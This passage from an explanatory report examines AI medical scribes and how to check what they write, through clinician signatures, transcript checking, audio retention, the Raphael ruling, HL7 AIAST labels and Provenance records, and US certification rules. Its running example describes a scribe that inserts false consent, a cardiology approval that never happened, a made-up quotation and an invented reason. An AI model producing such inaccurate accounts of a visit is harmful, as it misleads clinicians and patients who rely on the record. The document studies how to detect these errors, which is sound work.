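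There is some evidence that people read what they have to sign. CMS used to make supervising doctors rewrite medical students' notes before billing, but since 2018 it has let them verify the notes instead. AMA's *Are physicians required to redocument non-physician entries in the patient record?* reports that when Stanford Children's Health adopted the change, the share of student notes that supervising doctors reviewed rose from 4% to 84%. These figures don't show how many errors the doctors caught, and before the change doctors had little reason to open a student's note. CMS also allows verification only if the supervising doctor is present and personally carries out, or repeats, the examination and the decision making.

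The comparison with human scribes is weaker than it looks because custom limited what a scribe could write. An expert in AAPC's *Know Which Notes Can Be Counted When Scribes Do the Documenting*, advice from an association of medical coders, says that scribes should not document anything independently, except perhaps the patient's history and answers to routine questions about symptoms. The advice also describes auditors' concern about doctors who let others write their notes and then "merely" sign them. An AI scribe routinely drafts the assessment and plan, so using one keeps the doctor's signature from the old arrangement but removes the limit on what the scribe writes.

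### Britain puts the duty on checking

NHS England also makes the clinician responsible, but it asks for more than a signature. Its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, tells patients that staff must check a scribe's notes and letters before adding anything to the record. Digital Health reports that the guidance recommends extra validation in complex situations such as translation.

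Employers have duties too. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for information governance staff, tells organisations to review a tool's statistical accuracy and to make sure users check its output thoroughly, through policies, training and, where needed, audits. It ties this to the accuracy principle in British data protection law. The American equivalent is largely voluntary advice, such as UTHealth Houston's, which also urges organisations to monitor AI-drafted notes. The British approach still depends on clinicians reading the notes, but an audit gives the employer a way to check whether they do.

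### Stronger forms of attestation

Requiring the signer to declare more could strengthen the signature. In its advice on human scribes, CGS Medicare (2012, last reviewed January 2026) wants doctors to add a line after the scribe's entry confirming that the note accurately reflects their work. NHS England suggests ending letters with a line that discloses the scribe and confirms that the responsible professional has reviewed the text. Both lines are useful if the clinician writes them after reading. If the software adds them to every document, "has been reviewed" can be as false as the consent sentence in the blood-thinner draft.

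A more targeted design would list the riskiest sentences, those stating that a patient consented or a colleague agreed, and require the clinician to confirm or delete each one before the software accepts a signature. CMS's hospital guidelines offer a precedent on paper. They advise doctors who use preprinted order forms to sign the last page and initial each place where they have changed the printed text. For a single electronic document, CMS drops the initials on individual pages and accepts one signature on the final order.

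One objection is that clinicians will click through the confirmations as they do everything else. A commentator in RACmonitor's *Admission Order Regulation Change Brings Relief* writes that "it is the rare physician who reviews every order" in the inbox before authenticating, even though doctors assume legal responsibility for those orders. That is one experienced observer's impression, not a measurement, but a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and gets three prompts per note would face 60 extra confirmations a day. Careless clicking could also make matters worse, because the clinician would have specifically declared a false sentence to be true.

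Prompts might work better if clinicians had to enter specific information instead of just clicking. For "Cardiology was consulted and agreed", the software could leave blanks for the cardiologist's name and the time of the call, and delete the sentence if nobody filled them in. Hospitals already use a similar idea for spoken orders. *A 0454* (2013), CMS's guideline on hospital orders, calls for the person who receives an order to read it back to the person who gave it, which takes more attention than ticking a box. Such prompts would take time, and clinicians want scribes mainly to save time, so a hospital would have to limit the prompts to a few kinds of sentence. Only a trial could show whether they catch more inventions than a plain signature.

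### The four sentences under the signature rule

The clinician on the blood-thinner call knows nobody mentioned recording, so they have to delete the consent statement. Deleting it makes the note accurate but does not give the patient the choice they should have had, and the clinician still needs to tell them about the recording. The rule works less well in a clinic where the receptionist asks for consent, because the clinician would be vouching for a conversation they did not hear.

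The correct wording of the cardiology sentence depends largely on when the clinician signs. That evening, it is "will discuss with cardiology". If the call takes place the next day and the cardiologist agrees, the clinician can record the agreement with a name and a time, though the clinician's signature still cannot prove what the cardiologist said.

The quotation is harder to correct because the clinician may remember that the patient sounded unsure but not the exact words. The clinician should at least remove the quotation marks. An honest correction would also record that the patient agreed hesitantly and that nobody discussed bleeding, which would leave the clinician with a note that documents their own omission.

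The argument from incentives has a serious weakness. All four kinds of invention make the clinician look more careful than they were, because the note shows them asking permission, consulting a specialist, explaining the risk or having a reason. A signer has a strong motive to remove a false sentence that makes them look bad, but a much weaker one to remove a false sentence that would protect them in a dispute, especially if the recording will soon be gone. Most clinicians would still correct it out of honesty or concern for the patient, and fear of penalties is a further motive. But the signature rule depends most on those motives when the false sentence helps the clinician.

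Only the clinician can check the sentence about fall risk, but they may read it and sign because it sounds sensible. They have then adopted a reason the software supplied, and may sincerely remember it as their own if asked about it a year later.

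## The case for checking drafts against the recording

A signature shows who is responsible for a note, but not whether anyone checked it against the visit. People who favour checking want this done before the clinician signs. They think every sentence in a draft should be traceable to something said during the visit or already in the record, and that software should flag or remove any sentence that isn't.

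Checking drafts against the recording addresses the weakest point of the signature rule, which is that clinicians have little incentive to search for false sentences that make them appear careful. A comparison with the transcript works the same way whether or not a phrase like "risks discussed" reflects well on the signer, and it does not depend on the clinician's memory. The clinician still has to decide what to do about a flagged sentence, so the check does not replace the signature.

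### Linking each sentence to its source

The simplest method is to store each sentence of the draft with the transcript passage it came from. A clinician who doubts "Apixaban was chosen because of fall risk" can click on the sentence to read the passage or hear its audio. The drafting model can cite a passage as it writes each sentence, or a separate search can look for the closest passage afterward.

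According to the Becker's article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the New York health system linked every fact in its AI summaries of hospital stays to the original clinical note so that clinicians could verify it quickly. The same design would work with links to a transcript.

A link to the source shows where a sentence may have come from, but not whether the source supports it. For example, "Cardiology was consulted and agreed" would probably link to "I'll check with cardiology tomorrow". Anyone who opened the link would see the mistake at once, but a hurried reader might take the link itself as proof.

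Quotations allow a stricter test. Software can search the transcript for the exact words between the quotation marks and remove the marks if it does not find them. The search would have to ignore punctuation and filler words such as "um". The false quotation about bleeding risk would fail this test. Because the test needs little computation and no language model, a scribe should run it before printing any quotation.

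### Testing one claim at a time

A single sentence can mix true and false claims, so some systems split the draft into simple statements and test each one. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed at Stanford, that checks text about a patient against the rest of the patient's chart.

First, a language model rewrites the text as statements that each make one claim. It does the same with the other notes in the chart, and the system stores those statements in a searchable database. For each claim in the text, the system retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant chart statements, with their dates and note types. A language model then compares the claim with those statements, labels it, and briefly explains the label. "Supported" means the chart fully backs the claim, "Not Supported" means the chart contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not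 Addressed" means the chart does not mention it.

One AI-written summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the summary's claim Not Supported. This kind of check can therefore catch an invented reason for a real event, at least when someone has recorded the true reason.

The researchers tested VeriFact on 100 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive care records. For each patient they used two accounts of the hospital stay, one from the doctor's discharge summary and one written by a language model from the other notes. The final dataset, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, contains 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label was treated as correct. When all three disagreed,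 other clinicians decided the label. In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact's best agreement with these labels on AI-written summaries was 92.7%. Fox and colleagues cite 93.2% for the version published in *NEJM AI*.

The 93.2% agreement between software and clinicians does not show that the software is better than a doctor. Clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of single claims, and the preprint's best result for the software on single claims was 88.8%. The preprint's 92.7% was for whole sentences. The software was also trying to match a majority vote, which evens out individual slips and is easier to match than one other person's opinion. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were true to the chart, so a checker that approved everything would also have scored well. Where at least one clinician chose Not Supported, the three clinicians' agreement fell to about a third. Selecting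 doubtful statements guarantees some disagreement, but those are the statements a check is meant to catch. If 93.2% carried over to visit notes, software and clinicians would still disagree on about four sentences in a sixty-sentence note.

A checker that has only the chart to compare against will probably do worse on visit notes. The doctors' own summaries included things they had learned at the bedside or from notes missing from the database, and agreement on those summaries was only about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Most of what matters in an outpatient visit is also not yet in the chart. If a draft describes a talk about bleeding ten minutes earlier, the checker would label it Not Addressed whether the talk was real or invented. A checker for AI scribes therefore needs the transcript as well as the chart.

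VeriFact also treats whatever is in the chart as true, so if a clinician signed a note containing an invented approval last month, the system could label this month's repetition Supported. To avoid that, a checker would need a record of which earlier notes a scribe had drafted. Splitting the text into claims can also introduce errors. VeriFact's model took a sentence that listed several tests and their findings and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

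Other researchers have varied the method. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that labels each claim against the chart before a clinician reviews the labels. The clinician has the final say, but seeing the system's labels first may sway their judgment. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* instead turns each claim into a database query, so the patient's records never go to the language model. The physician can scan the returned rows without understanding the query. For an approval, a query could look for an entry by the cardiology team. An empty result would be a good reason to ask whether the team had approved, but it wouldn't prove that the approval was invented, since phone calls between colleagues often leave no entry.

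### Using a second model as reviewer

It takes less work to give a second language model the whole transcript and draft and ask what is wrong. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge, and much of its appeal is speed. *Artificial Authority*, a review of these judges, describes a test in which a model rated each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's ratings were close to the physicians', but they covered nine general qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. A summary could score well on most of these and still contain an invented sentence.

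*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to their census of three scribes, measured what such judges miss. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes from 117 consultations. Each pair contained a checked reference note and a copy with one planted error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in 202. They tested eight versions of a judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

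When a note contained added or altered content, the judges scored it below the error-free version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For missing facts, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%. Fox and colleagues explain that a judge can look up an invented sentence but has no text to examine when a fact is missing. The judge their own team uses in production did little better than guessing on missing facts.

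These results look encouraging because invented consent is added content. But a clinic has no error-free version of each note to compare with, so the 94% doesn't show what share of faulty notes the judge would catch there. The closest test on single documents used 300 clinical texts labelled by physicians, about half of which contained an error. With the threshold set so that 10% of the correct texts raised a false alarm, the judge caught 51.3% of the faulty ones. It had no transcript in that test, and having one might help.

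Missing facts matter for consent too. A patient might agree to a drug and then say, "Actually, let me ask my daughter first." A note that records only the agreement contains no invented words, so a check that starts from the note would pass it.

Rewording the instructions, taking votes and letting software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable detector of omissions. Fox and colleagues did better by reversing the claim check, so that software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. They built this both as a multi-step pipeline and as one long prompt for a reasoning model.

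| Results from Fox and colleagues | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Test notes with a planted omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete test notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Real scribe notes with a verified omission that it flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Real scribe notes without a verified error that it flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
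| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The jump in the false alarm rate from 6.2% to 44.2% on real scribe notes would give a clinician with 20 sound notes a day nearly nine false alarms instead of about one. Some of those alarms may be correct, since notes that the census panel cleared can still have gaps. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of those with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate a checker on its own notes before relying on any published rate.

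The pipeline is also poor at detecting inventions, because adding a false sentence to a note removes none of the true facts on the list. It scored the flawed note lower in only 66% of pairs with added or altered content. A thorough check has to compare the note against the transcript for inventions and the transcript against the note for omissions.

### Checking the blood-thinner draft

The invented approval is easy to catch. The transcript contains a plan to ask cardiology but no answer, so a claim-by-claim check should flag both the claim that cardiology was consulted and the claim that it agreed. The flag will still appear if the clinician has spoken to a cardiologist by the time of signing, because that call took place outside the recording. The flag means only that the software found no source, and the clinician can then supply one.

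The quotation fails the exact-word search, and the passage it should have matched, "I suppose so", shows the clinician how far the draft strayed.

A strict checker would flag the sentence about fall risk because nobody gave a reason on the call. A lenient one might accept it as a reasonable inference, particularly if the chart mentions a fall. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study from 2026 in which counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of flagged notes by a factor of nearly four. Leniency saves time for most of a note, but sentences that state what a clinician thought need the strict setting, because a lenient checker would let through invented reasoning.

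The transcript contains nothing about recording, so the software would flag the consent sentence, in this case correctly. But it would also flag the sentence if the clinician had asked properly before switching the scribe on, so the flag doesn't show whether the clinician asked. Asking again once the recording is running would put the exchange in the transcript, though the repetition would be slightly odd.

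Accurate statements in a note often have no source in the recording, because a clinician may look at a rash in silence or a patient may nod. Deleting every unsupported sentence would remove real findings along with invented ones, so flagging them is safer for most of the note. Automatic removal makes more sense for quotation marks, because the transcript should contain the exact words inside them.

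All of these checks also depend on the transcript being accurate. If the speech recogniser turned a pause into "yes, that's fine", a false statement of consent would match the transcript, as would a sentence based on a wrong speaker label. Catching such errors requires the original audio, so that someone can listen to the passage or a second recogniser can process it and flag where the two disagree.

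### How long to keep the audio

Checking a draft before signature requires keeping the recording for a few hours or days, but disputes arise later, often after a patient has read the note or suffered harm. By then the signer may be a party to the dispute. A recording could show that a patient never said the quoted words, or protect a clinician whose patient has forgotten a careful explanation. Employers could also use stored audio to audit signed notes.

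The case for deletion is that recordings contain other sensitive information. OIPC BC's *PIPA and AI scribes*, guidance from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, points out that scribes capture personal details that a clinician would leave out of handwritten notes. They also capture the voice itself, which can identify a person and allow inferences about age, ethnicity and emotional state. Voice data are extremely difficult to anonymise. Relatives and staff are recorded too. Privacy matters even more in psychotherapy, and The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports concern among both patients and practitioners. If a hospital kept every recording for years to settle a small number of disputes, hackers could steal an archive of its patients' most private conversations.

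In practice, audio is kept only briefly. The Amsterdam hospital keeps its audio for a week. In the lawsuit against Sharp, Saucedo alleges that the vendor kept his for about 30 days, a figure Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint* also reports. These two figures do not establish an industry norm. A clinic may be able to negotiate its own period, and OIPC BC advises clinics to ask vendors whether theirs is adjustable.

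A sensible compromise would be to keep the audio for a few weeks after the note appears in the portal, so that patients have time to read the note before the audio is deleted. The clinic could keep it longer only if someone disputes a sentence, and patients could ask for earlier deletion. This would help patients who read their notes promptly, but it wouldn't help with a malpractice claim that begins two years later.

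### The Raphael ruling in Washington State

A recording helps a patient only if the patient can get it. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Clark County Superior Court judge considered whether patients have a right to such recordings. Henry describes the decision in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, written for the American Medical Association, which had supported the clinic's position in court and calls the outcome a win for physicians.

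Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit with her doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in spring 2026 (in March, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*). They discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find a rheumatologist for Raphael, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. DAX, an AI scribe supplied by an outside company, recorded the visit. Raphael asked the court for access to the recording and sought a preliminary injunction, an order a court can make before a full trial.

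She relied on Washington's Uniform Healthcare Information Act, under which a patient can ask in writing to examine or copy all or part of their recorded healthcare information. The provider must respond as promptly as the circumstances require, and within fifteen working days at most. Among other exceptions, the provider can refuse if it has reasonable grounds to conclude that the material exists "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes".

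The clinic argued that the recording had only an administrative purpose. The American Medical Association and the state's medical and hospital associations supported the clinic in a joint brief, which compared recordings to dictation and handwritten notes. They argued that only the final note is used to provide care, because only that note reflects the physician's professional judgement. They said a contrary ruling would extend the act to temporary material that a machine generates while producing the record.

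On 7 August the court agreed with the clinic. It said that "administrative purpose" ordinarily means "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and that the recording fits this meaning because it saves the clinic's doctors time when they write up a visit. The act therefore does not require the clinic to disclose the recording.

The comparison with dictation is only partly convincing. Unlike a dictation tape, which holds the doctor's account of the visit, a scribe's recording holds the visit itself, including everything the patient said. The recording contains no professional judgement, which is an advantage when checking whether the patient said certain words. Writing the record may also be more than administration, since later clinicians base their care on it. Still, the court's reading is natural if the recording is used only to produce the note.

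The ruling has limited reach because a trial court's interpretation does not bind other courts, and this one concerns a single state's law with its own list of exceptions. It decides what a patient can demand under that law, and Henry mentions no ruling on how long a clinic must keep recordings. The associations also wanted recordings protected from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other, but the passages Henry quotes deal only with the act. Because of the word "solely", a clinic that used its recordings for treatment might lose the exemption, although one that used them to check drafts could probably call that quality assurance. Law360 suggests the dispute could be a sign of more litigation.

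### British Columbia's approach

Patients in British Columbia have a stronger claim to a recording, if it still exists. The province's Personal Information Protection Act covers private practices and most primary care clinics, but not health authorities or most hospitals. It gives people the right to access their own personal information, and OIPC BC tells clinics to have a process for giving patients any voice recordings or transcripts the clinic has kept. Patients can also ask for corrections.

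But the commissioner tells clinics not to keep voice recordings once transcription is complete, unless they have a clear and reasonable purpose for doing so. Checking the draft before signing it would very likely qualify. Keeping every recording in case of a dispute is harder to justify, although the act allows organisations to keep information they still need for legal purposes. A vendor that stores recordings for a clinic must follow the clinic's instructions on when to destroy them.

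The commissioner also expects patients to give express consent, aloud or in writing, before the clinician uses a scribe. The commissioner strongly recommends a written entry in the patient's file, which would provide the evidence of consent that the recording usually lacks.

Another rule, however, requires an organisation that uses personal information to make a decision directly affecting someone, such as a healthcare decision, to keep that information for at least a year so that the person can ask for it. It is unclear whether this covers the audio of a visit when the clinician decides on treatment during the conversation and never plays the recording back. A clinician who plays it back to check what the patient agreed to before prescribing would find it harder to argue that the rule does not apply.

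## The case for labelling machine-written text and recording its origin

Once the clinic has deleted the audio, readers cannot tell from an ordinary signed note which sentences the clinician wrote and which the software drafted. Supporters of labelling want the record to show permanently what a machine wrote, what it was working from and who reviewed the result, so that anyone who opens the note, and any software that processes it, can find this information.

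Labelling machine-written text can limit the harm from an invented sentence, although it will not stop a model from inventing one. A psychiatrist who sees that software drafted a quotation can ask the patient again. A checker such as VeriFact could exclude earlier machine-drafted notes from its evidence. If a vendor finds that one version of its model added "risks discussed" to notes about new drugs, a hospital could find and review every note that version drafted. John Moehrke, who works on health data standards, describes this kind of tracing in *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025) as a way to find decisions that need review.

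### The AIAST label

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, has a detailed guide to doing this, called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. HL7's FHIR standard divides a record into structured units called resources, so a lab result is one resource and a visit note can be another. The guide explains how to mark the resources that AI has influenced. Its nine credited contributors include Moehrke and people from the Medicare agency CMS and the research organisation MITRE.

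In the version that HL7 built in November 2026, every such resource must carry the code AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". For the blood-thinner note, the label would look like this, apart from a line that identifies the code list:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "DocumentReference",
  "id": "blood-thinner-call",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      {
        "code": "AIAST",
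        "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Every FHIR resource has a "meta" block at the top, so software can check a note, a prescription or a care plan for the label in the same way and without a second query. The label goes under "security" because HL7 counts the reliability and origin of data as security matters, along with confidentiality.

A label at the top of the note means only that AI influenced at least part of it. Software can be more precise by attaching the AIAST label to a single element (one named field within a resource). An extra code at the top then prompts the receiving software to look for labels further down. In HL7's example of a diagnostic report, only the conclusion and its diagnosis code carry the AI label.

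How precisely a record system can label machine-written text in a clinical note depends on how it stores the note. If the blood-thinner note is one block of text, the system can only label the whole block. If the note has separate sections, the system can label a machine-drafted assessment and leave the clinician's own section unlabelled. To label "Cardiology was consulted and agreed" on its own, the system would have to store that sentence as a separate item.

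### The Provenance record

A separate resource called Provenance records the software and its inputs, which the label does not identify, and points to the note it describes. The table shows an example for the blood-thinner call, with an invented product and time. Its layout follows worked examples such as HL7's *Provenance AI generated patient resource*.

| Field | Entry for the blood-thinner note |
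|---|---|
| Target | The visit note |
| Occurred | 2:13 pm on the day of the call |
| Reason | AIAST |
| Agent (author) | ExampleScribe, version 3.1, an AI device |
| Agent (verifier) | The clinician who signed the note |
| Entity (prompt) | The instructions that the vendor and clinic gave the model |
| Entity (model card) | The developer's description of the model |
| Entity (other inputs) | The call transcript and the patient's medication list |

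The AI device is a resource with fields for the manufacturer, version and owner. The model card describes the model, including who produced it and what data they trained it on. HL7 supports two formats for the card, one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one from the Coalition for Health AI, which announced the guide's use of its card in a blog post (CHAI, 2026).

The list of inputs would help a reader who doubts the cardiology sentence. It includes entries for a transcript and a medication list but nothing from cardiology, so the model had no cardiologist's reply to work from. However, the list only points to the transcript. If the clinic deletes the transcript once the clinician has signed the note, as NHS England typically advises, the reader can tell that a transcript existed but not what the patient said.

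The prompt document could show whether someone told the model to give a reason for every decision, which might explain the phrase "because of fall risk". Vendors may be reluctant to share their prompts, and HL7 warns that prompts can contain patient data and need protection.

AI scribes usually use one model to recognise speech and another to draft the note. At an August 2026 meeting summarised in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out that each step would need its own Provenance. Moehrke agreed that the guide does not address chains of models and took on adding a note to say so. Developers can still record each step themselves. One developer at the meeting saves the transcript as a separate resource, with its own Provenance and a label for dictation, before passing it to the next model.

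### How the label became mandatory

The project originally aimed to make finer distinctions about AI's influence. In *AI use Transparency in Healthcare*, Moehrke wrote that the goal was to show whether AI had authored the data, recommended it for a person to approve, or only assisted a human author. HL7 put a draft of the guide to a ballot in January 2026.

A build from the middle of that year strongly recommended using labels and Provenance together. HL7 did not enforce labels because they "may have adverse effects" in some uses, so a system could rely on Provenance alone. One plausible adverse effect is that a doctor gives less weight to a patient's genuine refusal of treatment because software wrote it down.

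A Provenance record points to the note, but the note usually contains no link back, so receiving software would have had to search for Provenance every time it opened a resource. "If you don't use the label, you're always probing for Provenance," Moehrke said at the August meeting. By then he favoured a mandatory label, and according to Health Samurai he reported almost universal support for one in the project's online discussion.

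The November build of version 1.0.0 makes the label mandatory and Provenance optional. Systems that create data must label every resource that AI has influenced. Systems that receive data must be able to recognise the label and must not treat missing Provenance as a sign that no AI was involved. The mid-2026 build had included a set of codes for giving the label more context, but HL7's list of changes for the November build records the removal of experimental codes. The mandatory label is therefore less specific than the 2025 plan. A note drafted entirely by AI carries the same top-level code as one in which AI filled in a single field.

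HL7 has not formally published the guide. The November build is marked "STU 1", meaning a first standard for trial use, but it also carries a notice that it is "not an authorized publication" and changes regularly. The guide's HL7 overview page still has a placeholder where the plain-language summary should be. The team said at the August meeting that it was aiming for publication and that another ballot was possible. Even after publication, vendors will have to follow the guide only if a law, a contract or another standard requires it.

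### Labels and human review

The AIAST label doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the text. If one clinician signs a draft unread and another rewrites every line, both notes carry the same label. A Provenance record can include a human verifier, and the guide's contributors have done this for their own work. The history HL7 shows for one of the guide's code lists names GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, as author and Moehrke as verifier.

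In a clinic, software would probably add the verifier automatically when the clinician signs. The entry would then be no better evidence of careful reading than the signature itself, and it could mislead people who take "verified" literally. HL7's mid-2026 build suggested that readers might need to scrutinise AI output less if a person had verified it. For the blood-thinner note, that would lead readers to trust the invented quotation more because a busy clinician had clicked "sign".

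A more useful record would show what the reviewer did to each part of the draft. If the clinician replaced the quotation with "patient agreed hesitantly", the system could create a second Provenance record naming the clinician as the author of that section. The AIAST label would stay because AI influenced the rest of the note, but a reader could see that a person wrote the account of the patient's agreement. Few clinicians would want to fill in these records by hand, so the software would have to create them from the edits.

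### When every note has a label

In a clinic that uses a scribe for every visit, every note will carry AIAST. The guide's definition of AI also covers almost any software logic that could affect how much people later trust the data. Doctors may soon pay little attention to the label. It could also give a careless signer an excuse ("the AI wrote that"), although under Medicare's rules the signer is responsible for the whole entry.

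One reply is that software will use the labels more than people will. A program that searches for notes from a faulty model, or excludes machine-written notes from a training set, works just as well when labels are common. For human readers, labels on single elements are more informative because a label on a machine-drafted assessment, for instance, stands out if the clinician's own account of the consent discussion just above it has none.

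A small deployment in Germany uses this approach. Malte Sussdorff, a developer at the software company cognovis, told the August meeting that his version of the guide was in live use at two outpatient practices with about ten doctors. His software turns speech into text, disguises the patient's identity and has a language model suggest structured entries. The doctor approves the suggestions, and the system saves the entries with their Provenance. Sussdorff was also building a display that puts an "AI assisted" marker beside any field AI has contributed to. Clicking the marker opens the Provenance.

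According to Health Samurai, Sussdorff needed about an hour with an AI agent to plan the changes and a day to make them, so development time need not be a serious obstacle. At the time of the meeting his system recorded only Provenance, but he decided during the discussion to add AIAST labels. The deployment shows that a small team can record the origin of data in everyday practice. It is not yet known whether doctors click on the marker, or whether they find more false statements when they do. His system saves separate structured entries, which are much easier to label than sentences in a long note.

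### Template text and copied text

Labels work less well for template text, the likely source of the recording-consent sentence in the blood-thinner note. Whether a program that inserts such text counts as AI is debatable. In the ballot version of the guide, HL7 said simple calculations and data transformations might not count as AI, though it wanted the guide to support recording them too.

Either way of labelling the note could mislead readers about where the template sentence came from. If one label covers the whole note, they may blame the language model for a sentence that the health system's managers chose. If single elements are labelled instead, the template sentence may have no label and look as if the clinician typed it. The second error is worse because readers would put most trust in a sentence that appears whatever happened during the visit. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*,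 an AIAST label on the note would not settle whether the disputed consent statement came from boilerplate or a model.

EHRs should also record the origin of template text. A Provenance record could name the template, its version and the person who approved it. A display could then mark those lines as "standard text", separately from AI drafts and words the clinician typed. The AIAST label doesn't require this, but the information is easy to capture because the EHR inserts the template itself.

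Copied text is harder to label. When a clinician pastes a scribe's draft into the EHR, the system receives it as ordinary text from a logged-in user. HL7 leaves it to the system that produces the data to declare that AI was involved, and puts detecting AI outside the guide's scope. An EHR that has no information about where pasted text came from can't make that declaration, so a note drafted entirely by AI could enter the record without a label.

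Labels can also disappear later. A clinician may copy an assessment from a labelled note into a new one without its label, and a printed or faxed letter has no hidden data fields to hold one. The guide covers only FHIR and does not yet support two older HL7 formats, CDA and v2. Many systems in the United States still exchange summaries of care as CDA documents. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the latest federal certification rule extends support for CDA by several years.

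Some of these losses are avoidable. A scribe can send its draft through a direct connection that preserves the label, and an EHR can keep labels attached when users copy text within it. A visible line in the text, like the disclosure that NHS England suggests for letters, remains after printing and faxing. But if some AI text still arrives unlabelled, readers can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled sentence. Partial labelling could even be worse than none if it leads readers to check unlabelled text less carefully.

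### Audit logs and digital signatures

An audit log is the EHR's automatic record of who opened, wrote, changed or signed an entry, and when. For the blood-thinner note, it might show that the scribe delivered its draft at 2:13 pm and that the clinician opened it at 6:40 pm, changed nothing and signed twelve seconds later. That would be strong evidence that the clinician had not read the note properly, because twelve seconds is too short to check even four doubtful sentences against their memory of the call. A longer interval would be weaker evidence that they had read it properly, since the note may have been open on the screen while they were on the telephone.

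In the United States, the federal health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets requirements for certified record software in *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025). The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete the actions recorded in its audit log, and must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log. Under ONC's guidance on the rule, a "user" can be a software program as well as a member of staff. A log can therefore attribute a draft to the AI scribe, provided the scribe connects under its own identity. If the clinician pastes the draft in, the log will probably show only the clinician.

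Logs are especially useful when someone suspects that a note was changed later. Suppose a patient complains in June, and the log shows that a clinician added "risks discussed" to a March note the day after the complaint. The addition may be an honest late entry, but readers will know when it was made. Provenance can travel with a note to another hospital, but the log usually stays in the system that created it, so a patient or an outside doctor must ask for it.

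A digital signature makes any later change to a note's text detectable. An ordinary electronic signature, by contrast, may be only a recorded click by a logged-in user. To create a digital signature, the software computes a short fingerprint of the note and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the signature against the note, and the check fails if someone has changed even "will discuss with cardiology" to "discussed with cardiology". A FHIR Provenance record has a field for such a signature.

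A scribe could also sign its original draft, and the clinic could keep that draft after deleting the audio. Comparing it with the final note would show which sentences the clinician added, removed or left unchanged. In a dispute like Saucedo's, that comparison and the log might establish whether a consent statement was already in the scribe's draft. They could not show whether anyone had asked the patient, because the log covers only actions in the record system, and the conversation took place outside it. If the clinician signs a note containing the invented quotation about bleeding risk, later checks of the digital signature will confirm that the clinician signed that exact text, but they won't show that the quotation is false.

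### What US certification rules require

No federal certification rule requires AIAST labels on clinical notes. However, ONC's certification programme for health record software has included rules on AI transparency since January 2025. Although the programme is voluntary, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

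The transparency rules apply to predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis. Developers must give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including who built and paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. ONC calls this information a model card. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

AI scribes fit these rules poorly. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the definition of a covered tool as technology "intended to support decision-making". A scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders might meet it, but one that only writes up the visit might not. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds that the duty applies when a tool comes as part of certified software, so a separate phone app could fall outside it. Even for a scribe the rules cover, the 31 attributes describe the product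 in general. A hospital could learn from them how often the scribe made mistakes in testing, but not whether it wrote the sentence about cardiology.

These requirements are about to end. In December 2025 ONC proposed, in its HTI-5 rule, to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions was to drop the model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* also listed the rules on tamper-resistant audit logs and audit reports for removal, which would have weakened the main existing evidence of who wrote what.

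Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule of 26 October 2026 was significantly scaled back. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact. According to Pennic, ONC kept the foundational privacy and security requirements, which include audit logs. But it dropped the model card and the risk-management duty for predictive tools, effective 28 December.

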